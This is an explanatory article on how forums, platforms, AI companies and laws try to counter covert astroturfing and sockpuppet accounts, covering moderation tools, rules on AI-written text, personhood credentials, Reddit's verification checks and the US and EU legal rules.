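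Reddit hopes language models can make some decisions of this kind. Its new Rules Hub checks posts against the intent of a rule instead of matching keywords. Android Authority (2026) explains that moderators still write the rules and choose whether the system flags, holds or removes a post. They can also test a rule on old posts first and read a log of the system's reasons. Moderators from more than 700 communities have tested Rules Hub. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules Hub and other tools will eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement functions. Some moderators have begged Reddit to keep AutoModerator, and ZURB reports their complaint that Rules Hub enforces only two of eight rules. Rules Hub also can't detect from a post whether someone paid for it.

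Shared lists save each community from identifying the same bots. BotDefense, a volunteer project, had listed 144,926 accounts and was protecting 3,650 subreddits when it announced its closure in 2023. Reddit now reportedly removes as many accounts in about a day and a half as the volunteers listed over years of work. A team member who posts as dequeued blamed the closure on Reddit's changes to its API, the interface through which outside software reads and moderates the site.

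Its successor, *Bot Bouncer*, also depends on reports. Someone submits a suspicious account, and software and volunteers classify it. If they classify it as a bot, every subreddit that uses the app bans the account, either soon after that if it has posted there in the past week or when it next posts there. Moderators can choose to have posts flagged or held instead, and can exempt members they trust. This is efficient, but one wrong classification can exclude a person from many communities. A moderator can lift the ban only in their own subreddit, so the person has to appeal to Bot Bouncer to clear the rest.

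The app covers some accounts that take part in inauthentic promotion, but its documentation rules out action against people who promote something "in a human manner", so the headphone maker's agitator is mostly outside its scope. This limit is sensible for a bot list because volunteers would make many more mistakes if they tried to judge everybody's motives.

Melissa O'Neill, in *On Being Officially Classed as a Robot*, describes such a mistake by Reddit's own filters. O'Neill, a computer science professor, had written a free novel and announced it in two subreddits. Reddit shadow-banned the account, which was in O'Neill's real name. O'Neill believes the filters, which look for hijacked accounts, reacted because the account had been idle for a long time, had hardly ever posted in those communities and linked to an almost unknown website. A moderator told O'Neill about the ban but couldn't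 lift it because it was site-wide, and Reddit rejected O'Neill's appeal without saying which rule the posts had broken.

To a moderator, a hobbyist who returns after several years to share something looks much like a bought account promoting a product. O'Neill, who had a second account and a blog, called the loss minor, but someone who depended on a support forum would lose more.

### Reports from members

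Members read far more of a forum than its moderators do, and regulars may notice when someone claiming to be a sound engineer gets a basic fact wrong. Their suspicions are more useful when several people form them independently. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) studied the records of Botometer, a tool that estimates how bot-like an account is. Its scores were more reliable for accounts that many people had independently checked than for those checked only once. Checking an account out of curiosity is different from reporting it, but moderators can reasonably take five unconnected reports more seriously than one.

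Moderators can't easily tell whether the members reporting a post are unconnected, since one operator can file five reports from five accounts. Discourse, a widely used forum program, partly addresses this by tracking how often each member's past reports were right, as Discourse's *Managing user reputation and flag priorities* explains. Newly bought accounts have no such record, but a patient agitator could build one by reporting real spam for a few months.

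Reports also bring quarrels. A moderator of a political subreddit told Lloyd and colleagues that the mere possibility of AI text led members to accuse one another of using it, which the moderator considered uncivil. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites a study of 140 art subreddits where suspicions of AI use sometimes went beyond what anyone could verify. A forum can reduce the damage by asking members to report suspicions privately instead of posting them in the thread.

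### Bans and public disclosure

When moderators ban an account, its operator loses whatever the account was worth but may return within minutes under another name. Reddit alerts moderators when a banned person appears to have returned. The app *Evasion Guard* acts only on alerts in which Reddit has high confidence, because the others are prone to false positives. It also ignores anyone the moderators have recently unbanned.

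When an attack persists, moderators need help from the company that runs the forum. A moderator of r/AskHistorians told Lloyd and colleagues about a wave of bots that used ChatGPT. The moderators reported it to Reddit's staff, who stopped it "through whatever they do on their back end". The moderator's vague description suggests that volunteers may never learn which signs gave the accounts away, and so can't look for them next time.

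Moderators can also publish what they have found, as r/changemyview's moderators did after the Zurich experiment. Disclosure warns other communities, which may recognise the same accounts or habits. But it also shows operators what to change, and a mistaken public accusation is much harder to undo than the removal of a post. When moderators can't identify the accounts, they can restrict the subject instead, as r/biohackers did with peptides.

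An agitator who stays polite and on topic may never give moderators grounds for a ban. If moderators ban someone on suspicion alone, they risk driving out an enthusiast, and other members may think the moderators are censoring an opinion. An agitator can encourage that belief by complaining loudly about the ban from another account.

### Written rules on AI text

When a forum has a rule on AI-generated comments, honest members know what is expected of them, and moderators can remove a comment without having to prove that it is wrong or harmful. Moderators still need another way to detect generated comments. In the summer of 2023, Lloyd and colleagues collected the rules of subreddits across Reddit and found that 4% had rules on AI. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the figure was 20%.

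Communities draw the line in different places, especially for text that a model has only edited.

| Community | Text written by a model | A person's text edited by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News (2026) | Not allowed in comments | Not allowed in comments |
| LessWrong (March 2026) | Allowed in a labelled block | Light editing allowed, heavy editing treated as model text |
| EA Forum (July 2026) | Software labels posts, but not comments | The label shows how much AI writing a post contains |
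| r/WritingPrompts (2023) | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| r/AskHistorians (2023) | Unwelcome | A moderator accepted translation of an expert's own answer |

The Hacker News guidelines include the rule "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." The site's moderator dang wrote in 2025 that generated comments had never been allowed, but was reluctant to add this to the guidelines, partly because the technology was changing quickly and members were handling the problem well. By March 2026 the site had added the rule, and a thread about the rule, usefulposter's *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments*, received 4,102 points and 1,582 comments in about a day.

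The rule is short and leaves little room for interpretation, but it also forbids members with poor English from using a model to correct their comments. The r/AskHistorians moderator would have let an expert write an answer in German and translate it with ChatGPT, because the ideas would still be the expert's. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts rejected every such exception, even though members had compared ChatGPT to a spellchecker. People use that subreddit to practise writing, so a generated story defeats the purpose however good it is.

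LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, permits generated text if the author puts it in a block that names the model. LessWrong's reason is that a post is a kind of testimony. Readers want to know what the author believes, and they are misled if the author can't explain a confident sentence because a model wrote it. An earlier rule required authors to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Moderators enforced that rule fairly consistently on new members but very inconsistently on established ones.

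Under the new policy, software rejects posts by either group if they score too high on an AI-text detector. One well-known member objected that the rule seemed to cover posts dictated by the author, tidied by a model and edited by hand. The moderators replied that dictation with light editing was fine, and that the member's earlier posts had scored 0.0 on the detector. Whether a post is allowed thus depends on both the detector score and the moderators' judgement. An established author can ask the moderators about the rule, but a new one may see only a rejection. *A letter to the editor* recounts how a newcomer who read LessWrong's rejected posts to learn the rules was surprised by how many the moderators had turned down as suspected AI text.

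The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, at first required authors to disclose their use of AI, but dropped the requirement within two months (Tremlett and Francis, 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*). Some authors added disclosures when they had used AI only for research, while others posted low-effort generated text and claimed to have edited it substantially (EA Forum, 2026). The forum now scans all posts with Pangram, a detector its moderators had found remarkably accurate, and labels them. It does not label comments, although much astroturfing takes place there.

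If self-disclosure failed among people who mostly had nothing to hide, it won't work on a covert campaign. Automatic scanning may catch careless operators, but an agitator who writes every word by hand complies with all five policies while concealing an employer. To address astroturfing, a forum needs a separate rule requiring members to declare any interest they have in what they recommend, which moderators will find even harder to enforce.

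### Whether to close the doors

Kingsbury expects many small forums to collapse under generated spam, perhaps within five or ten years, and has been putting more effort into meeting people in person. Making a forum private removes some of the reward for a campaign, because a planted recommendation that search engines can't read won't reach a chatbot's users. But Kingsbury doubts that attackers will leave small communities alone, since obscurity has never protected small mail servers and websites from spam.

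A forum can vet its applicants and still grow. The Bangladeshi Facebook group is private and checks its applicants, yet it has grown from about 500 members in its first months to 226,900. It can do this because its volunteers are willing to admit strangers and spend hours on the queue. During some weeks, one of them spent five or six hours a day on the group. Many of the volunteers Taposhi and colleagues interviewed had first come to the group for help, so a forum that turned such people away to save its moderators work would eventually run short of moderators.

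Restrictions on AI can also harm a forum even when membership stays open. Lloyd and colleagues cite a study which found that a ban on generated content reduced both the number and the quality of questions and answers on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network. Stack Exchange imposed the ban on communities that exist mainly to exchange information, so the result may not hold for a hobby board whose members chose the rule and come partly to socialize.

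Restricting who can join a forum protects best against operators who need large numbers of accounts. But it may help a single agitator who gets in, because members who believe everyone has been vetted have less reason to be suspicious.

A forum can instead limit what new members may do. One of Kingsbury's readers describes forums that keep newcomers in an introductory section until the moderators accept them, and may then require another year of participation before they can follow links or see pictures. A milder version would let anyone read and ask questions, but hold a new member's product recommendations and links for review. Someone with broken headphones could get help on the first day, while the headphone maker's new accounts would have to wait for a moderator to approve their recommendations. The rule would not stop an employee who has already been giving good advice on the forum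 for years.

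## Identity checks, company enforcement and law

Moderators can hold a new member's product recommendations for review, but they can't tell whether 40 new members are all the same person. A site that could tell people apart could limit each person to one account and keep out those it had banned. Asking for real names would help, but some members need a pseudonym. Proof of personhood is meant to confirm that a different person is behind each account, ideally without revealing who they are.

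### One account per person, without a name

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that a person would obtain once and could then use on many sites. The proposal requires that an issuer give each person only one credential, and that nobody be able to connect that person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer compare their records. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and companies that build identity systems, so some of them had a commercial interest in the idea.

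Someone who wants to join an audio forum that asks for such a credential first goes to an issuer, perhaps a government office, and shows that they are a real person who hasn't enrolled before. They might appear in person or present a passport, which requires offline checks to obtain. Adler and colleagues don't specify the cryptography, but in one common design the credential is a long secret number, s, that the person's phone creates and the issuer signs in a disguised form without seeing it.

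When the forum asks for proof, the phone calculates

tag = H(s, forum's address)

where H is a function that always gives the same output for the same inputs but that nobody can feasibly run backwards to find s. The phone sends this tag with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the forum that the tag comes from a secret the issuer has signed, without revealing which one. The forum stores the tag and learns nothing else about the person.

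If someone tries to open a second account, their phone produces the same tag and the forum rejects the account. A banned member can't return with that credential either, whereas today a replacement account costs 9 cents. A knife forum has a different address, so the formula produces a different tag there, and neither forum's operators can tell that the person belongs to both. To allow three accounts per person, a forum can add a number from 1 to 3 to the formula's inputs.

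Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single issuer could shut people out or abuse its records. A person could then get one credential from each. With four issuers and one account per credential, one person could open four accounts, so an operator would need ten people to open 40.

### How other checks compare

Sites already use several cheaper or simpler checks, but most either fail to show that two accounts belong to different people or reveal more than a forum needs.

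| Check | What it shows | Does it limit accounts per person? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code | Someone has access to a number | Only by raising the price | Numbers are cheap and help companies track people |
| Passkey | Someone unlocked a device | No | One person can create many |
| Identity document | A named person | Yes, if the site remembers the document | Exposes the name, and AI can fake images of documents |
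| Biometric credential | A distinct person whose body a scanner has measured | Yes | People must trust the company that scans them |
| Other personhood credential | A distinct person known to an issuer | Yes | People can lend or sell it |

A passkey is a secret key stored on a device or in a password manager. To log in, the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, and the device signs a message from the site. The site never receives the fingerprint, so it can't tell whether the same finger unlocked the passkeys for ten other accounts.

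Document checks don't have this problem, but Adler and colleagues warn that AI can produce a convincing selfie of someone holding a driving licence. Operators can also buy photographs of real people holding their passports. A site that collects such images has to protect them, because a leak could connect a member's name to everything they have posted.

Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, develops World ID, the best-known biometric credential. Its Orb device photographs people's eyes to check that they haven't enrolled before. If iris data leaks, people can't replace their irises as they would a password. Kenya suspended enrolment in 2023, and Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt in 2024.

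Some objections apply to every kind of credential. People without the right documents or a suitable phone may lose access to a forum. Adler and colleagues note that a government might force sites to hand over records, so the design has to prevent tracking even then. Few members of a support forum can check that the cryptography works as promised, so someone afraid of an abusive partner or a repressive state may reasonably stay away.

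### Reddit's check on suspected accounts

After the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would need to know whether users were human and would use outside services to find out, according to Social Media Today. The check Reddit announced on 25 March 2026 was much narrower, requiring accounts to show that a person is behind them only if their behaviour or technical signals suggest automation. Novaknown lists posting speed as one such signal. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Huffman said these requests would be "rare" and that Reddit might restrict accounts that fail.

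Reddit started with passkeys and was considering World ID. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) reports that Reddit might also have to use government ID in Britain, Australia and some US states, where laws require age checks. Huffman called this the least private and least preferred option, and said Reddit would never receive the identity information. PPC Land (2026) reports that many users still objected, and several said they would leave if Reddit made ID checks mandatory.

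The policy also introduced an "App" label for registered bots. It did not restrict AI-written text across the site, because Reddit wanted to know whether a person was behind an account, not whether that person used AI to write.

Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed this check because each had a researcher behind it, which is true of a passkey. Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts, and a passkey check could let the operator of a similar account recover it with a fingerprint. World ID would have been a bigger obstacle if Reddit had allowed only one account per person, because the researchers would have needed 34 people. A forum facing sockpuppets therefore gains much more from limiting how many accounts each person can have than from only confirming that a human is present.

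Identity checks can also fall on real people wrongly suspected of being bots. According to PPC Land, Reddit planned to use informal comments calling someone a bot as one of its signals. Such accusations are unreliable, and a campaign could use them to make its critics verify themselves. One user said she lost her Instagram account after being mistakenly flagged as a bot and could not recover it even after sending in videos of herself. A passkey request is a small nuisance compared with that, but an eye scan would be a more serious demand.

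### People who lend their identity

Proof of personhood limits how many members one person can pretend to be, but it doesn't reveal who pays that person. An employee of the headphone maker who praises its products under a pseudonym is a distinct human and would pass every check in the table. So would the honest researchers whom Russian operators hired through an invented research centre.

People can also pass the check and then hand over the account. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a site lets one credential unlock many accounts. Similarly, bots can already forward CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep them out, to people who solve them for a fraction of a cent. Lending would be harder if credentials expired and the original owner had to confirm them again, but an owner could be paid to do that too.

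Paying people to lend their credentials still costs the operator more than buying an account. Suppose people charge $20 to verify an account and hand it over. By the cost formula, this adds 50 cents to each surviving comment if the account makes 50 comments before a ban, and $25 if moderators ban it after one. Each person also can't use the same credential to sell another account on that forum. An operator who loses accounts every week would have to keep finding new people, any of whom might report the scheme.

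For 40 long-lived accounts, though, the initial cost would be only $800. A company could afford that, and a government could order its employees to enrol. The supporters who lent their phone SIMs to Druking's group in South Korea would probably have lent their credentials too. Personhood checks are therefore less effective against a campaign with committed supporters than against a lone spammer.

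### Digg's two months as an open forum

Digg, a link-sharing site that Reddit overtook years ago, relaunched as a rival forum, opened to the public in January 2026 and closed in March. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) quotes a memo from Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, who wrote that spammers noticed within hours that links from Digg still helped pages rank in Google's search results. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own software and outside vendors. "None of it was enough," Mezzell wrote, because the company could no longer trust that votes and comments were real.

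Bots may not have been the only cause of the failure. Daily Dot reports that the company also said it had not found "product-market fit", meaning that too few people wanted what it offered. The two problems probably made each other worse, because a forum with few real members has less genuine activity to outweigh fake votes. Blaming bots is also more comfortable for a company than admitting that its product was unpopular, and this one published no estimate of how much activity was fake.

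Mezzell mainly describes search spam and automated accounts, which isn't evidence that a covert political or commercial campaign closed the site. The case does show that a new forum can struggle when its old name attracts spammers before it has experienced moderators or years of data on normal behaviour. Digg has since returned as an aggregator of AI news, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

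### Reddit's figures for fake votes and spam

In July 2026, Reddit said its systems were revoking nearly 2 million fake votes a day and had cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. The company checks signals as soon as someone creates an account, then uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour and artificial praise that older systems missed. It also said it had reduced false positives by more than 40%, according to Social Media Today's *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views* (2026).

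News reports disagree about the period over which the 20% fall occurred. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the previous three months, while Social Media Today describes a fall from a year earlier. A 20% fall within three months would be much faster progress. Neither comparison shows how much spam people still see.

Reddit produced all these figures itself, and no outsider has the voting records needed to check them. Reddit also has a reason to publish favorable figures, because it sells authentic conversation to advertisers. PPC Land (2026) notes that Huffman had already given the vote figure in June, in a post about the value of such conversation.

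The number of votes Reddit removed is hard to interpret without knowing how many it missed. Two million a day could be 90% of 2.2 million fake votes or 10% of 20 million. If buyers had paid 2 cents for each revoked vote, they would have lost about $40,000 a day, which is enough to frustrate them. Reddit also has to revoke votes quickly. If early votes count most, as they did in its old formula, a vote revoked the next morning may already have changed a post's ranking.

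Huffman also said that Reddit was blocking up to 23 million spam views a day. This must be an estimate, because Reddit can't count views that it prevented. If the figure refers to the 25,000 posts and comments that Reddit catches daily, the company is assuming that each would have had about 920 views.

Figures on exposed influence operations would better show how Reddit handles covert campaigns, but they are rare. In 2018, Reddit banned 944 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Of the 282 that had earned any karma, routine moderation had removed 145, or just over half, before the investigation began. Novaknown found no report of a comparable Reddit ban between 2024 and 2026. By contrast, X took down over 13,000 accounts in October 2026 that it connected to Russian, Chinese and Iranian networks. Reddit may have removed such accounts without announcing it, or failed to find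 them.

In October 2026 Reddit also announced plans to require people to log in to read the site, partly to curb scraping and automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). An operator's software already needs accounts to post, so the requirement would do little to hinder a campaign. It may be a greater burden on volunteers and researchers who collect public comments to look for coordination.

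### How AI companies ban operators

An AI company can look for campaigns in its customers' requests. Automated classifiers scan prompts and answers for signs of misuse, but a request for one friendly comment about headphones looks harmless on its own. Anthropic's 2025 report on misuse describes software that summarises individual conversations and then summarises those summaries to reveal patterns across hundreds of requests. An investigator can then read the suspicious conversations.

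Investigators also start from tips. A social media company might pass on a set of suspicious posts, and the AI company can search for customers who generated the same text. After finding one, it can look for others who share payment details, network addresses or nearly identical instructions. It then bans their accounts and may give other companies the information they need to find the fake members who posted the text.

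A ban interrupts the work, but the operator can open another account, which Musser estimates costs only about $6.84 in lost labour. The information investigators gain is often more useful than the ban, because prompts and work reports can reveal an operator's aims, clients and other accounts.

None of these measures work on a model that runs on the operator's own machine. Adler and colleagues note that users can also delete the code that adds a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as generated. An operator who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company is easier to catch if the host looks for misuse. So bans by AI companies mostly affect people who want the best commercial models or don't bother to avoid them, and platforms still have to identify everyone else by their behaviour.

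### What the laws cover

Most laws on fake online activity regulate selling, automation or platforms. None of the four below covers every kind of astroturfing, and they apply differently to a headphone company than to a foreign political campaign.

| Law | Whom it binds | Headphone company's secret praise | Covert foreign political campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on fake reviews and testimonials | Businesses that create, buy or sell them | Covered | Not covered |
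| California's bot law | People who use bots to deceive Californians | Covered if software runs the account | Covered only if it aims to influence a vote |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them | Covered mainly through marks in generated text | Covered in principle if the text is used in the EU |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms | Platforms must let users declare advertising | Large platforms must reduce the risk |

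#### Fake testimonials

Since October 2024, a rule from the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has banned businesses from creating, buying or spreading reviews or testimonials from people who don't exist or haven't used the product. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

The rule defines reviews as appearing on sites or pages at least partly devoted to reviews, so posts in an ordinary forum thread may not count. But its definition of a testimonial includes promotional messages that readers are likely to take for a customer's own experience, such as a planted comment from an invented sound engineer. The rule also forbids buying or selling fake likes, followers and similar signs of influence to mislead people for a commercial purpose, a ban that may well cover upvotes.

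The case is less obvious when a real employee sincerely praises the company's product. The FTC's rule covers undisclosed testimonials by a company's managers, and some by other employees that the company spreads. Under the FTC's older Endorsement Guides, people should disclose any connection to the seller that readers wouldn't expect. The guides interpret the law against deceptive advertising, and the FTC can't seek a fine just because someone ignored them.

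Two cases from 2019 show why the FTC wanted a rule with penalties. Managers at the skincare company Sunday Riley had used fake accounts to review its products on Sephora's website and asked staff to do the same. The settlement required no payment. Another company, which had sold fake followers, views and likes, agreed to a $2.5 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it. In December 2025, FTC staff warned ten companies that they might be breaking the new rule. The same month, the agency cancelled a 2024 order against an AI writing service that could generate detailed fake reviews. It therefore seems more willing to pursue businesses that use fake reviews than the makers of software that writes them.

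The EU has long had a simpler prohibition in its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans traders from posing as consumers. The ban applies whether a person or a model wrote the words, so a comment by the headphone maker's employee, posted without disclosing the job, could break it even if every word were sincere.

#### Bots that hide what they are

Since July 2019, California law has barred people from using a bot to mislead someone in the state about the fact that it is a bot, in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing the bot.

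The law defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". A hybrid account may not meet that definition, because a court might decide that the comments result from a person if an employee chooses each thread and approves each draft. The law also doesn't cover a campaign intended only to make people angry about immigration, not to influence an election or a sale. There was hardly any public enforcement of the law in its first six years.

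Other states have taken narrower approaches. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses that use chatbots in trade to tell consumers when they might mistake one for a human. The law could cover a bot that recommends headphones, but not one that spreads a political rumour.

#### Transparency under the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that talk directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output so that software can detect it. Organisations that publish generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

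The EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for its rules on marking and disclosing AI-generated content. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks, but left the date for disclosing generated text on public matters unchanged.

A covert campaign can evade each duty. The marks help only if they survive editing and the forum checks for them. A 40-word comment also leaves little room for a statistical pattern. A comment about headphones may not count as a matter of public interest. The Act applies to foreign organisations whose AI output is used in the EU, but a regulator would have to identify the operator before fining it.

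#### Duties on platforms

The Digital Services Act places duties on platform companies, which regulators can find. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risk that people will manipulate their services, including through fake accounts and automation, and take steps to reduce it. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

The first list of very large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, from April 2023, included Facebook, TikTok and Twitter but not Reddit. Platforms not on the list have lighter duties, such as giving reasons when they remove content and letting users appeal. Small firms are exempt from many of these, so hobby forums have little legal obligation to look for sockpuppets.

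The Commission's cases so far concern larger sites. In December 2024, it opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, including coordinated manipulation, after Romania's top court annulled the first round of the presidential election. A year later, it fined X €120 million, partly because X sold blue check marks that users could mistake for proof of identity. The X case matters for any forum that labels verified members, because a badge that shows only that somebody paid, or touched a fingerprint reader, can make a sockpuppet more credible than it would be without one.

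#### Operators abroad

Prosecutors have had to use other laws against foreign operators. In February 2018, the United States charged 13 Russians and three companies over the Internet Research Agency's campaign, with offences including conspiracy to defraud the government. Prosecutors could not bring the individuals to court, and in 2020 they dropped the charges against two of the companies.

Seizing infrastructure has worked better. In July 2024, the US Justice Department seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm whose software used AI to invent personas, many of them supposedly American. X suspended the accounts. The department did not need a law against sockpuppets, because it argued that the operators had violated sanctions and money laundering laws by buying US domain names to register their bots.

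Paid agitators inside the country are easier to prosecute, but only if investigators can show whom they work for and that they know who their employer is. US law requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register as its agents. In September 2024, prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by American commentators. They did not charge the commentators, some of whom said they had been deceived about the source of the money.
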